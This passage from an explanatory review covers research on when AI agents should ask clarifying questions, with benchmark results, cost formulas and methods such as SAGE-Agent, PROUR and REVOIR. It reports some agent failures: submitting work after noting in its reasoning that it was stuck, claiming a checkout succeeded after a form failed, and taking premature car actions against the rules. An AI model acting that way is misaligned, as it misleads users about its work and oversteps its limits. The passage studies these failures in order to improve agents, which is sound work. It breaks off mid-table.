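An agent could find nearly every blocker by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues measure two things. Recall is the share of a task's blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

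Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers and resolves four of them, its recall is 4/5, or 80%. If only four of its questions were relevant, its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%, which is too high for an agent that asks so many irrelevant questions. An agent that asks four questions on the same task and resolves three blockers with three of them has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an Ask-F1 of 67%.

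The formula measures good behaviour imperfectly. It weights all blockers equally, even though asking which plan to delete matters far more than asking how to word the confirmation email. It also counts a question as relevant if it targets any blocker, so an agent could repeat a relevant question without losing precision.

Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026. The first results column below shows pass@3 when the agent was given every answer in advance, and the second shows pass@3 when the agent decided when to ask.

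| Tasks | Model | All answers supplied | Agent has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
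| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

On the software tasks, no model found much more than a third of the blockers. More than half of the questions the two GPT models asked were relevant, so these models could write good questions but seldom recognized when one was needed. Opus found more blockers than the GPT models, but only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. Trinh and colleagues think blockers are harder to notice in software tasks because models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they always have a reasonable default, while a term like "overcrowded school" more obviously lacks a definition.

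The drops in pass@3 are real, but the way tasks were selected makes them about as large as they could be. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if the selection models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model came close to 90% when given all the missing information. This excludes gaps that an agent could fill with a sensible guess, like the benign ones that Pu and colleagues left in.

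Having several blockers per task makes the drop even larger, because the agent must resolve all of them to pass. If an agent finds each blocker 61% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all four in a typical SQL task on 14% of its attempts (0.61⁴). It has a 36% chance of finding all four in at least one of three attempts, which is close to the 39.3% that Opus scored. Opus therefore found more than half of the gaps even though its score fell from 91% to 39%, so recall is a better measure than the pass rate of how well an agent notices gaps.

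### Three ways to fail

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong, and found a different pattern of failures for each model family.

The GPT models acted confidently on wrong assumptions. On SQL tasks, between 73% and 93% of their tool-use failures were calls to the right tool with the wrong parameters, an error that a schema check does not catch. Giving them the question tool made little difference because they rarely detected that anything was missing.

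Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed a problem and failed to act on it. In 45% of the SQL task failures that the classifier attributed to not aligning with the task's requirements, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. It also explored at length without taking the decisive step. Noticing a gap and asking about it are therefore separate skills, and a developer can tell which one the model lacks by reading its reasoning.

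Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad questions that often missed the information it needed, and it was poor at judging whether its answers were right. On SQL tasks, it responded well to outside information. When it could ask, it stalled much less but made more errors in the calls it carried out. It did not show this improvement on software tasks.

These percentages are shares of particular kinds of failure, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs across all runs. Trinh and colleagues also describe the patterns as stable properties that the models acquired in training, because they recur in both kinds of task. But all these runs used one research harness, SWE-agent. In a follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran several models in other harnesses and found that the patterns changed, so how a model fails apparently depends on the software around it as well as its training.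 GPT-5.5, for example, tended to ask early in SWE-agent, but in Codex it explored more before asking and often submitted its work despite visible errors.

### Newer models on the same tasks

The models in the table are several generations old, and results have since improved a great deal. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* is a public ranking of more than 40 systems as of early December 2026. Its scores are most likely the share of tasks solved within three attempts.

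| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The margins of error are four to six points, so the order of the top two could be chance, but the gain over Opus 4.6 is too large to be. When Muse Wonder has to ask, it does about as well as Opus 4.6 did in the paper with every answer supplied from the start (an average of 80% over the two kinds of task). The ranking and the paper aren't fully comparable, since Opus 4.6 averages only 24% in the paper when it has to ask. Newer models would presumably also do better with all the answers supplied, so some of the gap between asking and having the answers may remain. Even so, the paper's finding that no frontier model recovers more than a fraction of its full performance is out of date.

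Progress has also been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3, below the 39.7 of its predecessor GPT-5.5, though the margins of error overlap. Part of the recent gain may come from training aimed at this skill, since two thirds of the tasks are public and Trinh and colleagues had already shown that training can improve it.

The ranking probably overstates how well agents do in ordinary use, because Scale Labs tells each agent in advance that a knowledgeable human is available and that it should use the question tool when the environment doesn't provide an answer. Commercial harnesses may give no such advice, and the HiL-Dynamics follow-up found that some strongly discourage questions once the agent has begun to implement its plan. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex solved only 7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 3%. The same models score about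 40 in the ranking. The comparison is rough, because the follow-up may have used only the software tasks, where scores are lower. But the default settings are closer than the ranking's to what a user gets when typing a vague request into a coding agent. Across all harnesses and settings, the follow-up found that the persistent weakness was recall, meaning that agents could ask a good question but failed to detect when one was needed.

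### What people leave out

Annotators inserted the blockers in HiL-Bench. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026), the gaps arise from the way different people phrase a request. The study used 74 tasks for agents that operate a web browser, of which 38 involve finding information and 36 involve an action such as ordering food or sending a message. A language model played 44 different users, including retired people, students and specialists. Each simulated user saw the complete instruction, rewrote it as that person might, and answered up to five questions from the agent.

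With nine models as agents, average task completion fell from 68.9% on the original instructions to 44.1% on the rewritten ones. Older users left more unsaid than experts. Unstated requirements were the main cause of 22.9% of the losses for older users and 6.2% for experts. People who know least about a task may therefore depend most on the agent to notice what they omitted. However, these results reflect a model's impressions of older people and experts, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

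Agents rarely asked about the omissions. Most of the omissions were in the information tasks, where GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of the runs with a simulated user's request and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. The other seven models asked in at most 5% of these runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never asked. On the action tasks, Astra asked in 53.5% of runs and Opus in 49.3%, so these two models are evidently more careful when they are about to change something. An agent that asks only before an action will still write reports that answer the wrong question, although a wrong search result does less harm than a wrong order.

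The nine models asked 609 questions. Only 24% concerned something the user had omitted, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Models that asked more questions did not necessarily notice more omissions. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15% of them concerned an omission, compared with 42% of the 65 questions DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked.

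Some of the 53% was what users wanted, although it looks like a waste of their time. On action tasks, agents asked a question in 78% of runs when the user had asked to review things first, mostly to get approval, compared with only 16% when the user had simply told them to act. The 24% is also less exact than it looks, because a language model labelled which requirements the user had stated. Two human annotators agreed with 85% and 88% of its labels, but it labelled 83% of all requirements as stated, so much of that agreement could be chance.

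Noticing omissions would have prevented only some of the lost points in this study. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user told it and still got something wrong. In another 17.1%, it lost points only on requirements that the user had never mentioned, and a good question might have helped most in these cases. In one run, a user wanted to travel but didn't mention the year. Gemini 3.8 Flash assumed 2025, the passenger form failed, and the agent reported that it had arranged the checkout. The agent should have used the form's failure as a second chance to notice that the year was missing.

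Li and colleagues also forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Task completion on the rewritten requests barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. Forced questions helped a great deal in InteractComp, but there the simulated user had exactly the details that the agent lacked. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated user's answers in the main runs added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. When an agent asked which year a user meant, all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent didn't ask and passed. The result is weak evidence against asking real users, who would usually know which year they wanted. It does show that forcing an agent to ask a question doesn't necessarily make it ask about the right missing detail. On information tasks,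 the share of requirements that users had mentioned by the end didn't rise.

### Noticing a gap every time

Pass@3 doesn't measure how often an agent misses a gap that it's able to notice, so Kirmayr and colleagues also report Pass^3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all three attempts. Fifty of their tasks contain an ambiguity. For example, the driver wants to go to Paris, and there are several routes. In some versions, the car's stored preferences show that the driver always takes the fastest route, so the agent fails if it asks the driver which route to take. In the other versions, only the driver knows, and the agent fails if it sets off on the wrong route without asking.

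GPT-5 solved 34 of these 50 tasks (68%) at least once in three attempts and 18 (36%) every time. In the 16 tasks it solved only some of the time, it handled the ambiguity correctly in one attempt and failed in another, with the same request and the same information. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, solving 68% at least once would imply a success rate of about 32% per attempt, and only 3% of tasks would have been solved all three times. The actual 36% suggests that GPT-5 handles some ambiguities reliably and others correctly only about half the time.

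No model in the study solved more than half of the ambiguous tasks every time. Kirmayr and colleagues attribute this mostly to premature actions, in which the agent changed something in the car before it had the information it needed. They see a tension between satisfying the driver's request and following the rules, and the models tended to favour the request. The same tendency appears in the impossible tasks, where the better models scored at most about 60%, counting only tasks in which they admitted every time that they couldn't help. Some inconsistent results have a different cause, since an agent may notice what is missing, ask the right question and then break one of the test's 19 rules. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models are probably more consistent.

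A developer who tries "Cancel my subscription" once and gets a sensible question back has therefore learned little about what the next customer will see. Running the same request many times gives a better idea. Moving checks out of the model and into ordinary code also helps, because the code gives the same result every time. The harness already has the list of plans from the first lookup, so it can block any cancellation when there are several plans and the user's messages don't name one. Such a rule covers only the gaps that somebody anticipated, and it would also block a call even when the support ticket had made the right plan clear.

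## Deciding whether to ask, look it up or assume

Horvitz's LookOut decided what to do by weighing benefits against drawbacks, and an agent can do the same calculation when a tool call is missing a parameter. The calculation is easy to do by hand, but its inputs are hard to estimate accurately.

### The price of a question and the price of an error

Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p. A wrong guess costs the user L, which covers discovering the mistake, undoing it and living with whatever can't be undone. A question costs the user c, mostly the time it takes to read and answer. If the agent guesses, the user loses (1 − p)L on average. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the user loses c. A question therefore pays when

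(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L

If a wrong guess loses the user 30 minutes and a question takes 2, the agent should ask whenever p, the probability that its guess is right, is below 1 − 2/30, or about 0.933. An agent that is 90% sure should still ask, because guessing would lose the user 3 minutes on average. At 95%, the average loss falls to 1.5 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. With six equally likely readings of "Cancel my subscription", p is 1/6 and guessing would lose the user 25 minutes on average, far more than the 2 minutes a question takes.

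Sometimes the user's answer doesn't help, such as when they reply "the one I don't use" and the agent can't match that to a plan. If the answer helps only 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent with its original guess, the benefit of asking falls to 0.6(1 − p)L. The agent should then ask only when p is below 1 − 2/18, or 0.889, so at 90% it should now go ahead without asking. An agent that writes poor questions therefore has less reason to ask them.

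L depends on the action and varies far more than c. If the provider can restore a plan with one click, a mistake might take 3 minutes to fix, and the agent should ask only when it is less than 33% sure. If ending the storage plan deletes the family photos for good, the user might put the loss at ten hours or more. The agent should then ask unless it is at least 99.7% sure, and hardly any guess from a one-line request is that certain. With the same confidence, the agent may be right to end the news plan at once but ask before ending the storage plan.

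Looking something up often takes less time than asking. If a lookup takes k minutes and finds the missing value with probability q, trying it before asking takes k + (1 − q)c minutes on average, compared with c for asking right away. The agent should therefore try the lookup first when k is less than qc. For example, reading the user's latest support ticket might take 0.1 minutes and find the value 40% of the time. If asking takes 2 minutes, qc is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent should read the ticket first and ask only if the value isn't there.

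The weak point in this calculation is p, because an agent can be overconfident. If it is 95% sure of its guesses but right on only 80% of such requests, it will guess, and its users will lose 6 minutes on average to avoid a two-minute question. A developer can check for this by logging each guess with the agent's confidence and counting how many guesses were right.

### How SAGE-Agent picks a question

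The basic rule covers one question, but an agent missing several parameters also has to choose which question to ask. Suri and colleagues, who supplied the subscription example, built SAGE-Agent to calculate which one to ask.

A language model first proposes possible tool calls. For each parameter, it either fills in a value or marks it as unknown. A program computes the certainty of each call by multiplying one factor per parameter. The factor is 1 if the model filled in a value, 1/n if the value is unknown but has n possibilities, and 0.0001 if it is unknown and could be almost anything, such as free text. For example, if a cancellation call has two unknown parameters, one with three possible values and the other with two, its certainty is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. If any call's certainty reaches a set threshold, the agent makes that call without asking the user.

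If not, the model drafts five questions and labels each with the parameters it is about. The program scores them by their expected value of perfect information, which here means how much a truthful answer would raise the chance that the agent's best candidate is the right one. It sorts the candidates into groups according to the answer each would imply, adds up the highest certainty in each group, and subtracts the highest certainty overall. Normalised so that they add up to 1, the six possible calls have a certainty of 1/6 each:

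| Question | Groups it creates | Chance of being right after the answer | Gain over 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subscription? | 3 groups of 2 | 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Pause or end? | 2 groups of 3 | 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Which one, and pause or end? | 6 groups of 1 | 6 × 1/6 = 1 | 5/6 |

The combined question is worth more than the other two added together, because the call is right only if both values are right. For the same reason, "pause or end?" becomes more valuable once the user has named the plan. Only two candidates then remain, and the answer would raise the agent's chance of making the right call from 1/2 to 1.

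For each parameter in a question, the program then subtracts 0.5 from the question's score for every time the agent has already asked about that parameter. If the best remaining score is below a tenth of the leading candidate's certainty, or the agent has used up its allowance of questions, the agent stops asking and carries out the leading candidate. Otherwise it asks the best question, uses the answer to rule out values, and repeats the calculation. If a call fails, the agent can also ask about the error. The appendix's written advice on tuning the stopping rule is backwards, because under the formula a fraction higher than a tenth makes the agent stop sooner.

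The penalty can make an agent stop asking too soon, even in an ordinary conversation. Suppose the agent asks the combined question and the user replies "the one I don't use", which leaves all six candidates open. Repeating the combined question now incurs a penalty of 1 and scores −1/6, and the two simpler questions score −1/6 and −1/3. All three scores are below the cut-off, so the agent picks one of the six calls and runs it, although by the basic rule a second attempt would take 2 minutes and could save 25. An agent shouldn't act just because it has no acceptable questions left.

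### What ClarifyBench found

To test the method, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, with 92 tools for editing documents, controlling a vehicle, trading stocks, booking travel and managing files. They count 241 explicit, 213 ambiguous and 198 infeasible requests. For the ambiguous document requests, they hid up to three values from a successful tool call, had GPT-4o write five requests that left those values out, and had a person choose the most natural one. The ambiguous requests in the other areas came from an existing benchmark. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and then makes an average of 2.4 further requests per conversation.

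Coverage in the table is the share of tool calls that the agent made with the right parameters. All the systems use GPT-4o.

| System | Ambiguous: coverage | Questions | Explicit: coverage | Questions | Infeasible: coverage | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with a question tool | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 | 58.9% | 2.21 |
| Same, with tool definitions in the prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 | 61.5% | 2.03 |
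| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 | 65.3% | 2.63 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 | 67.3% | 1.26 |

SAGE-Agent's reduction in questions is a stronger result than its gain in coverage. On ambiguous requests, it asked about half as many questions as the plain agent and still got more calls right. The paper's reported coverage gain of "7–39%" is relative, and equals 4 to 17 percentage points. The 4-point lead over the best competing method could be due to chance, given how widely results varied between tasks.

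That lead may also have little to do with asking questions. SAGE-Agent was ahead by almost as much, 3.6 points, on explicit requests, where the user had already supplied everything. Other parts of its design, such as writing out several candidates before acting or recovering from errors, probably account for some of the advantage. SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one question per explicit task, when the ideal number is zero.

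Suri and colleagues separately tested the agent with and without the repetition penalty on 70 tasks of each type. With the penalty, the agent asked 18% to 27% fewer questions, and its other scores changed by less than 3%. Most of the questions it dropped were evidently redundant, at least with a simulated user who gives a clear answer the first time.

### Four assumptions that don't hold

SAGE-Agent treats any value that the model fills in as certain. If the model proposes a single call to end the storage plan, the agent gives that call a certainty of 1 and runs it, even if the model had no basis for choosing "storage". The calculation can be a good way to choose among gaps that the model has marked, but it can't detect a gap that the model has filled with a guess. The GPT models in HiL-Bench tended to fail by filling gaps this way.

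It also treats all the possible values of a blank as equally likely, though in practice some are usually much more likely than others. Suppose a support ticket makes it 80% likely that the user means the music plan, with 10% for each of the others, and 95% of people who write "cancel" want to end the plan. The best guess is then right 76% of the time. Asking which plan would raise that by 19 percentage points, saving an average of 5.7 minutes if an error wastes 30. Asking whether to pause or end would raise it by only 4 points, saving 1.2 minutes, which is less than the question takes. With equal odds, the pause-or-end question would appear to save 5 minutes, so an agent that uses equal odds will ask about things that most users would consider obvious.

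Multiplying the factors assumes that the parameters are independent. If the user wants either to end the music plan or to pause the storage plan, one question about the plan settles both parameters. An agent that treats them as independent considers four possible calls, and after the user answers "storage", it then asks about pausing. Suri and colleagues allow one answer to restrict another parameter's values when the tool's rules require it, such as when a plan can't be paused, but this doesn't cover patterns in what people want.

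The most harmful assumption is that all errors are equally bad. The score measures only the chance of being right, so ending the wrong plan counts the same as pausing the right one. Suppose the agent knows that the user means the storage plan and is 90% sure that they want to end it. Wrongly ending the plan would lose the user 600 minutes, and wrongly pausing it would lose them 5, because they would just have to write again. The expected loss is 0.1 × 600, or 60 minutes, for ending the plan and 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 minutes, for pausing it. If the agent can't ask, it should pause the plan, even though the user probably wants to end it. SAGE-Agent would end the plan because that is the more likely call. Developers can fix this by replacing certainties with expected losses, but someone has to estimate a loss for each action.

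### A question for the user or a fact to check

SAGE-Agent directs all its questions to the user, who often isn't the best source. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. Another agent looks up the booking and the available flights but never asks what the passenger means by "later", and books the wrong flight. Only the user can say what they want. An agent can find out most of the rest from records, rules and tools, including what the user owns, what the provider allows and whether an earlier step worked.

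The researchers call the choice between these sources uncertainty routing. They used GPT-5.5 to help sort 19,022 moments of uncertainty in records of agents working on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for shops and airlines. They identified the world as the source in 89.1% of these moments and the user in 10.9%. In 645 cases, the agent had asked the user for something it could have retrieved itself.

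The 89% figure doesn't measure how often questions are important. It counts steps, so one conversation can contribute many, including steps where nobody would think of asking the user, such as checking a sum or confirming that an earlier cancellation went through. A mistake about what the user wants may also ruin the whole task, while a failed lookup often only requires another lookup.

The PROUR system decides whether an agent should ask the user, look for information itself or act, based on the kind of uncertainty the agent faces. At each step, a model writes five interpretations of what the user wants, proposes possible next actions and works out how likely each action would be under each interpretation. If different interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If the interpretations agree but the action is still unclear, the agent looks for more information in its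 environment. If neither kind of uncertainty is large, it acts.

PROUR measures both kinds of uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. The average entropy within the interpretations measures the uncertainty the agent should resolve by looking things up. The entropy of the pooled interpretations minus that average measures their disagreement about the goal, which the agent should resolve by asking the user. A simplified example has two interpretations instead of five. If one leads with certainty to ending the music plan and the other to pausing the storage plan, the average is 0 and the pooled entropy is 0.69. The disagreement is therefore 0.69, which exceeds the cut-off of 0.25, so the agent asks. If both mean "end the storage plan" but each splits evenly between two plan numbers on the account, the average is 0.69 and the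 disagreement is 0, so the agent looks up the number.

Disagreement about the goal takes priority because what the agent needs to look up may depend on what the user wants. The agent can still list the user's plans before asking anything, since PROUR counts a lookup with an obvious purpose as an ordinary action.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 165 τ-bench tasks, using Qwen3-8B as the agent:

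| System | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| SAGE-Agent, rebuilt on the same model | 21.1% | 34.5 |
| PROUR, checking the world only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| PROUR, asking the user only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| PROUR, with a prompted model choosing the source | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The version that can only ask the user gets more than two thirds of the full gain, although user-side uncertainty makes up only a ninth of the cases. This supports the suspicion that missing information about what the user wants does disproportionate harm. The full system scores three points higher than the ask-only version, but this could be chance, since one of the two test areas has only 50 tasks. Part of the gain comes from a small model that Li and colleagues trained to write the questions; with the same model untrained, success was 22.5%.

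The success rates are low because Qwen3-8B is a small model, far behind current ones. The gain carried over to a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose success rate rose from 37.1% to 48.2%. But PROUR needs 30 model calls for each decision, and its cut-offs suit only the model they were tuned for. When Li and colleagues switched to another model, GLM-4-32B, success was 33.3% with the old cut-offs and 37.0% with new ones. PROUR also misses uncertainty when its interpretations agree. If all five are "end the storage plan", it asks nothing.

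### When agents copy an answer from somewhere else

Some sources look like facts about the world but only show what other people chose. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write input files for GEOS, which simulates fluids and stresses underground. In one part of the study, they removed either 89 or 184 values from the instructions for eight tasks, ranging from software defaults to physical properties such as rock density. The agents could consult a "supervisor", a language model that had the complete instructions.

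The agents asked questions in only 2 of 64 trials. In half of the trials, the prompt told them to infer values where they could, because each question would take up a researcher's time. The other half used a neutral prompt. Agents asked in one trial from each half, so the prompt doesn't explain why they asked so rarely. Instead, they read the example files that come with GEOS and copied values from similar simulations. For one task, Ho and colleagues searched the examples for the 26 missing values and found 15 of them. One common value for the viscosity of a fluid appeared in 210 files.

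Ho and colleagues conclude that the example library served as an easier substitute for the supervisor, which fits what the agents did. They also conclude that agents will consult a person more if they have no such substitute, but this is a prediction, because every trial included the library. They propose blocking the relevant examples in a later experiment.

Copying a missing value from other files can be reasonable. The viscosity of water is the same in everyone's simulation, and a researcher would find a question about it tiresome. But the permeability of a particular rock is the researcher's choice, and finding a value in 51 other files shows only that it is common. The input files were worse when values were missing, scoring about 0.83 for similarity to the correct files, compared with 0.92 for complete instructions on a somewhat larger set of tasks. Having the supervisor available made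 no difference to the score, as expected, since the agents almost never used it.

A subscription agent does the same thing when it cancels the music plan because most customers who cancel a plan cancel that one. Other customers' choices are a reasonable basis for estimating p, but the agent is still guessing, so the basic rule applies.

### Weighing the outcome itself

A method from September 2026 deals with several of SAGE-Agent's weaknesses. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe REVOIR, which asks only if

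value of asking > value of acting now

Each side is an expected reward minus the burden on the user. If the reward is avoiding an error that causes a loss of L, and the answer always resolves the uncertainty, the comparison reduces to the basic rule. But the reward can be anything a developer can score, so a nearly right result can count for more than a disastrous one.

For a question-answering task, REVOIR has a language model write five hypotheses about what the user means and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model drafts five questions and predicts how a user with each intention would reply to them. For each reply, it updates the weights, writes the response it would then give, and scores that response. It averages the scores for each question and subtracts a penalty for long messages, which applies to the first question as well as to repeats. Finally, it compares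 the best question with responding straight away.

Other methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty most, even if the answer wouldn't affect what the agent should do. By asking "Why are you leaving us?", an agent might learn a lot about a customer without changing which plan it should end. REVOIR gives such a question no value. To measure the difference, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version that maximises information instead of reward, and tested both on ambiguous factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B. The information-maximising version scored at most 0.540 for correctness, with an average of 5.3 questions. REVOIR scored 0.537 with an average of 1.9 questions and 0.553 with 5.6.

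The differences in correctness are small, and the whole range is narrow, from 0.495 when the same model answered immediately to 0.619 when it was given the right answer. An ordinary prompted agent reached 0.541 with 3.8 questions, so REVOIR saves the user effort but barely improves the answers on this test.

REVOIR did better on ADAPT, a benchmark in which a household robot cooks in a text-based simulation for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given a few examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, while asking far fewer questions, which suggests that choosing the right question and using the answer well matter more than asking often.

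Like SAGE-Agent, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it may reject a question that would help only if followed by a second. The users in both tests were language models. REVOIR also relies on a model's estimates of reward, which may be wrong, as any agent's estimate of p may be.

### Moving the decision into code

In all these methods, a language model supplies the estimates and a program makes the comparison. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, argues for this separation in general, because when one model call both assesses the situation and chooses the action, a developer can't easily tell which part went wrong.

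Sun's simplest test uses a calendar assistant that needs a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees. A model judges whether the conversation contains all four in usable form. If it does, the code creates the event. Otherwise, the code has the model ask a question. With Granite 4 micro, a very small model, this design succeeded in every run. An agent that made the same decision inside a single prompt succeeded in 75% of runs with two details missing, 60% with three and 10% with four. There were only ten runs of each scenario, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

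With Llama 3, the coded version failed in a quarter of the runs where one detail was missing. According to the records, the model correctly reported that only the duration was missing, and the code correctly chose to ask, but the question was about the start time, which the user had already given. Once Sun restricted the question writer to the missing details, these failures disappeared without any other change to the system.

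Another test used 50 questions whose answers were missing from the first search results but turned up in later ones. When the model was prompted to decide whether to stop or search further, it succeeded on 14%. When the same model scored whether the passages were sufficient and code made the decision, it succeeded on 88%. (Both figures are two points lower in Sun's text.) In 64% of the prompted model's failures, it wrote that the answer wasn't in the passages and then stopped anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed the same way in HiL-Bench. Code can prevent this failure because a low score always leads to another search.

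In a third test, an agent had to identify one of 200 people from a partial description. In the hardest version, coded control succeeded every time, while a model with the same policy in its prompt succeeded 35% of the time. This comparison is less fair because, after a wrong pick, the code could work out which other candidates the mistake had ruled out, but the prompted model didn't receive that updated list. The result therefore shows the benefit of tracking candidates more than the benefit of coded decisions.

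Granite 4 micro and Llama 3 8B are weak models, and Sun expects better ones to close some of the gap. Coded decisions still have a practical advantage for a subscription service, because the provider can set L for each action in one place, with a high value for ending a storage plan and a low one for pausing a news plan, and every conversation will use the same values. But the code can't detect when the model's p is wrong, and it will make the same mistake every time it gets the same bad estimate.

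### When a stated assumption is the best choice

If the agent acts and reports its assumption, a wrong guess costs less, because the user may catch it early. Let n be the chance that the user notices the mistake in the report, r the cost of correcting it at that point, and e the cost of reading the extra sentence. The expected cost of a stated assumption is

e + (1 − p)(n × r + (1 − n) × L)

Take an error that costs 30 minutes if the user discovers it on the next bill and 4 minutes if they correct it at once, a question that costs 2 minutes, and a sentence that costs 0.1. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how the best option changes:

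| Situation | Silent guess | Stated assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure, 90% of users notice a mistake | 6.0 min | **1.4 min** | 2.0 min |
| 80% sure, 50% notice | 6.0 min | 3.5 min | **2.0 min** |
| 80% sure, correction is impossible | 6.0 min | 6.1 min | **2.0 min** |
| Six equally likely calls, 90% notice | 25.0 min | 5.6 min | **2.0 min** |
| 99.9% sure, 90% notice | **0.03 min** | 0.11 min | 2.0 min |

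If users are attentive and can easily correct mistakes, an agent that states its assumption should ask only when it is less than 71% sure, compared with 93% for an agent that guesses silently. Stating the assumption therefore works well when the agent has a fairly good guess and the user can reverse the action. When the agent has no idea, it should ask instead. If the provider has already deleted the files, stating the assumption only lets the user discover the mistake sooner. A silent guess is better for details that almost nobody would dispute, such as the language of an invoice, because even one extra sentence wastes the user's time.

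REVOIR makes the same comparison, since its value of acting includes what the agent would learn from a correction. One version of the question-answering test ended with the agent's answer, while another let the user reject the answer and explain why. When corrections were possible, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method tested needed more. At its best score in each version, REVOIR's total fell from 5.6 questions to 3.6 questions and corrections combined, with about the same correctness.

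The test favours acting first, because a wrong answer to a factual question does no harm while it waits for a correction, and the simulated user checks every answer. Customers who skim a confirmation email notice far fewer mistakes, so their n is much lower, and a developer who has never measured n would be wise to assume it is low. The agent can also make its mistakes easier to correct by choosing a reversible action. If it is fairly sure about the music plan but not about how to cancel it, it can pause the plan, tell the user, and offer to cancel it.

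## When in the task to ask, and how to word the question

An agent that has already cancelled the wrong plan gets much less from the user's answer than one that asked first, but the cost rule gives an answer the same value whenever it arrives. Wording matters too, because an agent that words its question badly may ask for something the user doesn't know, or something that doesn't affect what the agent should do.

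### What a late answer can still save

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe the loss from a late answer with a simple bound. V(0) is the value of the answer at the start of the task, V(t) is its value at time t, and C(t) is the agent's commitment, meaning the share of its work that already depends on the missing information:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

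An answer that would have saved the user 30 minutes at the start can save at most 18 minutes once the agent has committed 40% of its work. When an agent cancels a subscription, the committed share of the work, C, jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step. C is still 0 after the agent lists the three plans, because listing them doesn't depend on which one the user means. It reaches 1 when the agent ends a plan that the provider can't restore.

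The bound is more useful as an intuition than as a formula. Gulati and colleagues define C as a share of the actions taken so far, so if the first action depends on the answer, C is already 1 and the bound gives the answer no value, even with 29 actions left. Measuring C against the work in the whole task makes more sense. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo committed work, which is true of deleted files but not of a draft email.

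They predicted how commitment would grow rather than measuring it directly. They expected answers about goals to lose their value quickly, because a goal affects almost everything the agent does, and answers about inputs to stay useful for longer, because an input affects only the steps that use it.

### Supplying the answer at five different times

To test these predictions, Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues and ran them more than 6,000 times with four models from 2025. They removed the tool for asking questions and sent the missing fact themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They sent it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. For comparison, the agents also did each task with complete instructions and without ever receiving the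 missing fact.

The scores below are pass@3, and a pair is one task attempted by one model.

| Benchmark and gap | Pairs | Complete instructions | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
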